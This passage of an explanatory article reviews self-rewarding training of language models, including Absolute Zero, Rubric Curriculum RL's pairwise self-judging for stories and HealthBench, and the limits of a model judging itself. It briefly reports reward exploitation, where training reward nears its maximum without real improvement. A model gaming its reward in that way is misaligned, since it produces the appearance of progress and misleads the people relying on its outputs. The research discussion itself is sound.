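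Countdown is still arithmetic, and its answers are unusually easy to check. He and colleagues argue that such rewards can scale because a compiler or a proof checker stays reliable however good the model becomes. That is true of compilers and proof checkers, but their own experiment used a language model as the checker. For code, an interpreter can check the answers. He and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, a system that creates its own programming tasks and runs code to get the correct solutions, without problems or solutions written by people.

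### Judging stories and health answers

No program can check how good a story is, but a model may still be able to pick the better of several. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) first tested this by having Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. This win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for the larger model.

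They then turned these comparisons into a reward. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses to a prompt on one criterion, and each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The software adds another criterion every 100 updates. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

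The changing criteria are meant to prevent the model from exploiting a fixed target. When Motwani and colleagues used fixed criteria and absolute scores, the training reward nearly reached its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. With their own method, improvement continued beyond 1,000 updates. GPT-5.2 chose the trained Qwen3-4B's stories over the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the fixed criteria. Human readers chose them 70.5% of the time, which is much stronger evidence than judge scores alone because a judge model may favor the same features that training exploited. On another writing benchmark, however, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training.

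The method also worked on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a judge model scores against criteria written by physicians. The abstract reports that the trained model outperformed the starting model by 14.6% on the full benchmark and by 25.4% on a subset of criteria that several physicians had agreed on. Both results were better than those from training with a separate list of criteria for each question. The reward did not require physicians to rate the model's answers.

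Judging can supply information that average confidence lacks because the judge sees the finished text and has a specific question to answer. If a character dies in the first scene of a story and speaks in the last, the contradiction may affect only a few of the thousands of token probabilities, but a judge checking for consistency can base its whole verdict on it. However, the judging criteria are outside information because they define what counts as good, much as the examples of good writing did for the corrected reward of Wang and colleagues.

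A judge made from the same model also has the same gaps in knowledge. If the model never learned that two drugs interact, it may recommend them together and then approve the recommendation. A criterion such as "mentions dangerous interactions" would not help, because the judge would not detect the omission. A frozen judge may also fail to recognize improvements once the trained model becomes better than it.

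Comparing responses in pairs also cannot show whether any of them is good enough, because their average share of wins is always one half, whatever their quality. If all eight answers to a health question are dangerous, one of them still wins the most comparisons, and training makes that answer more likely.
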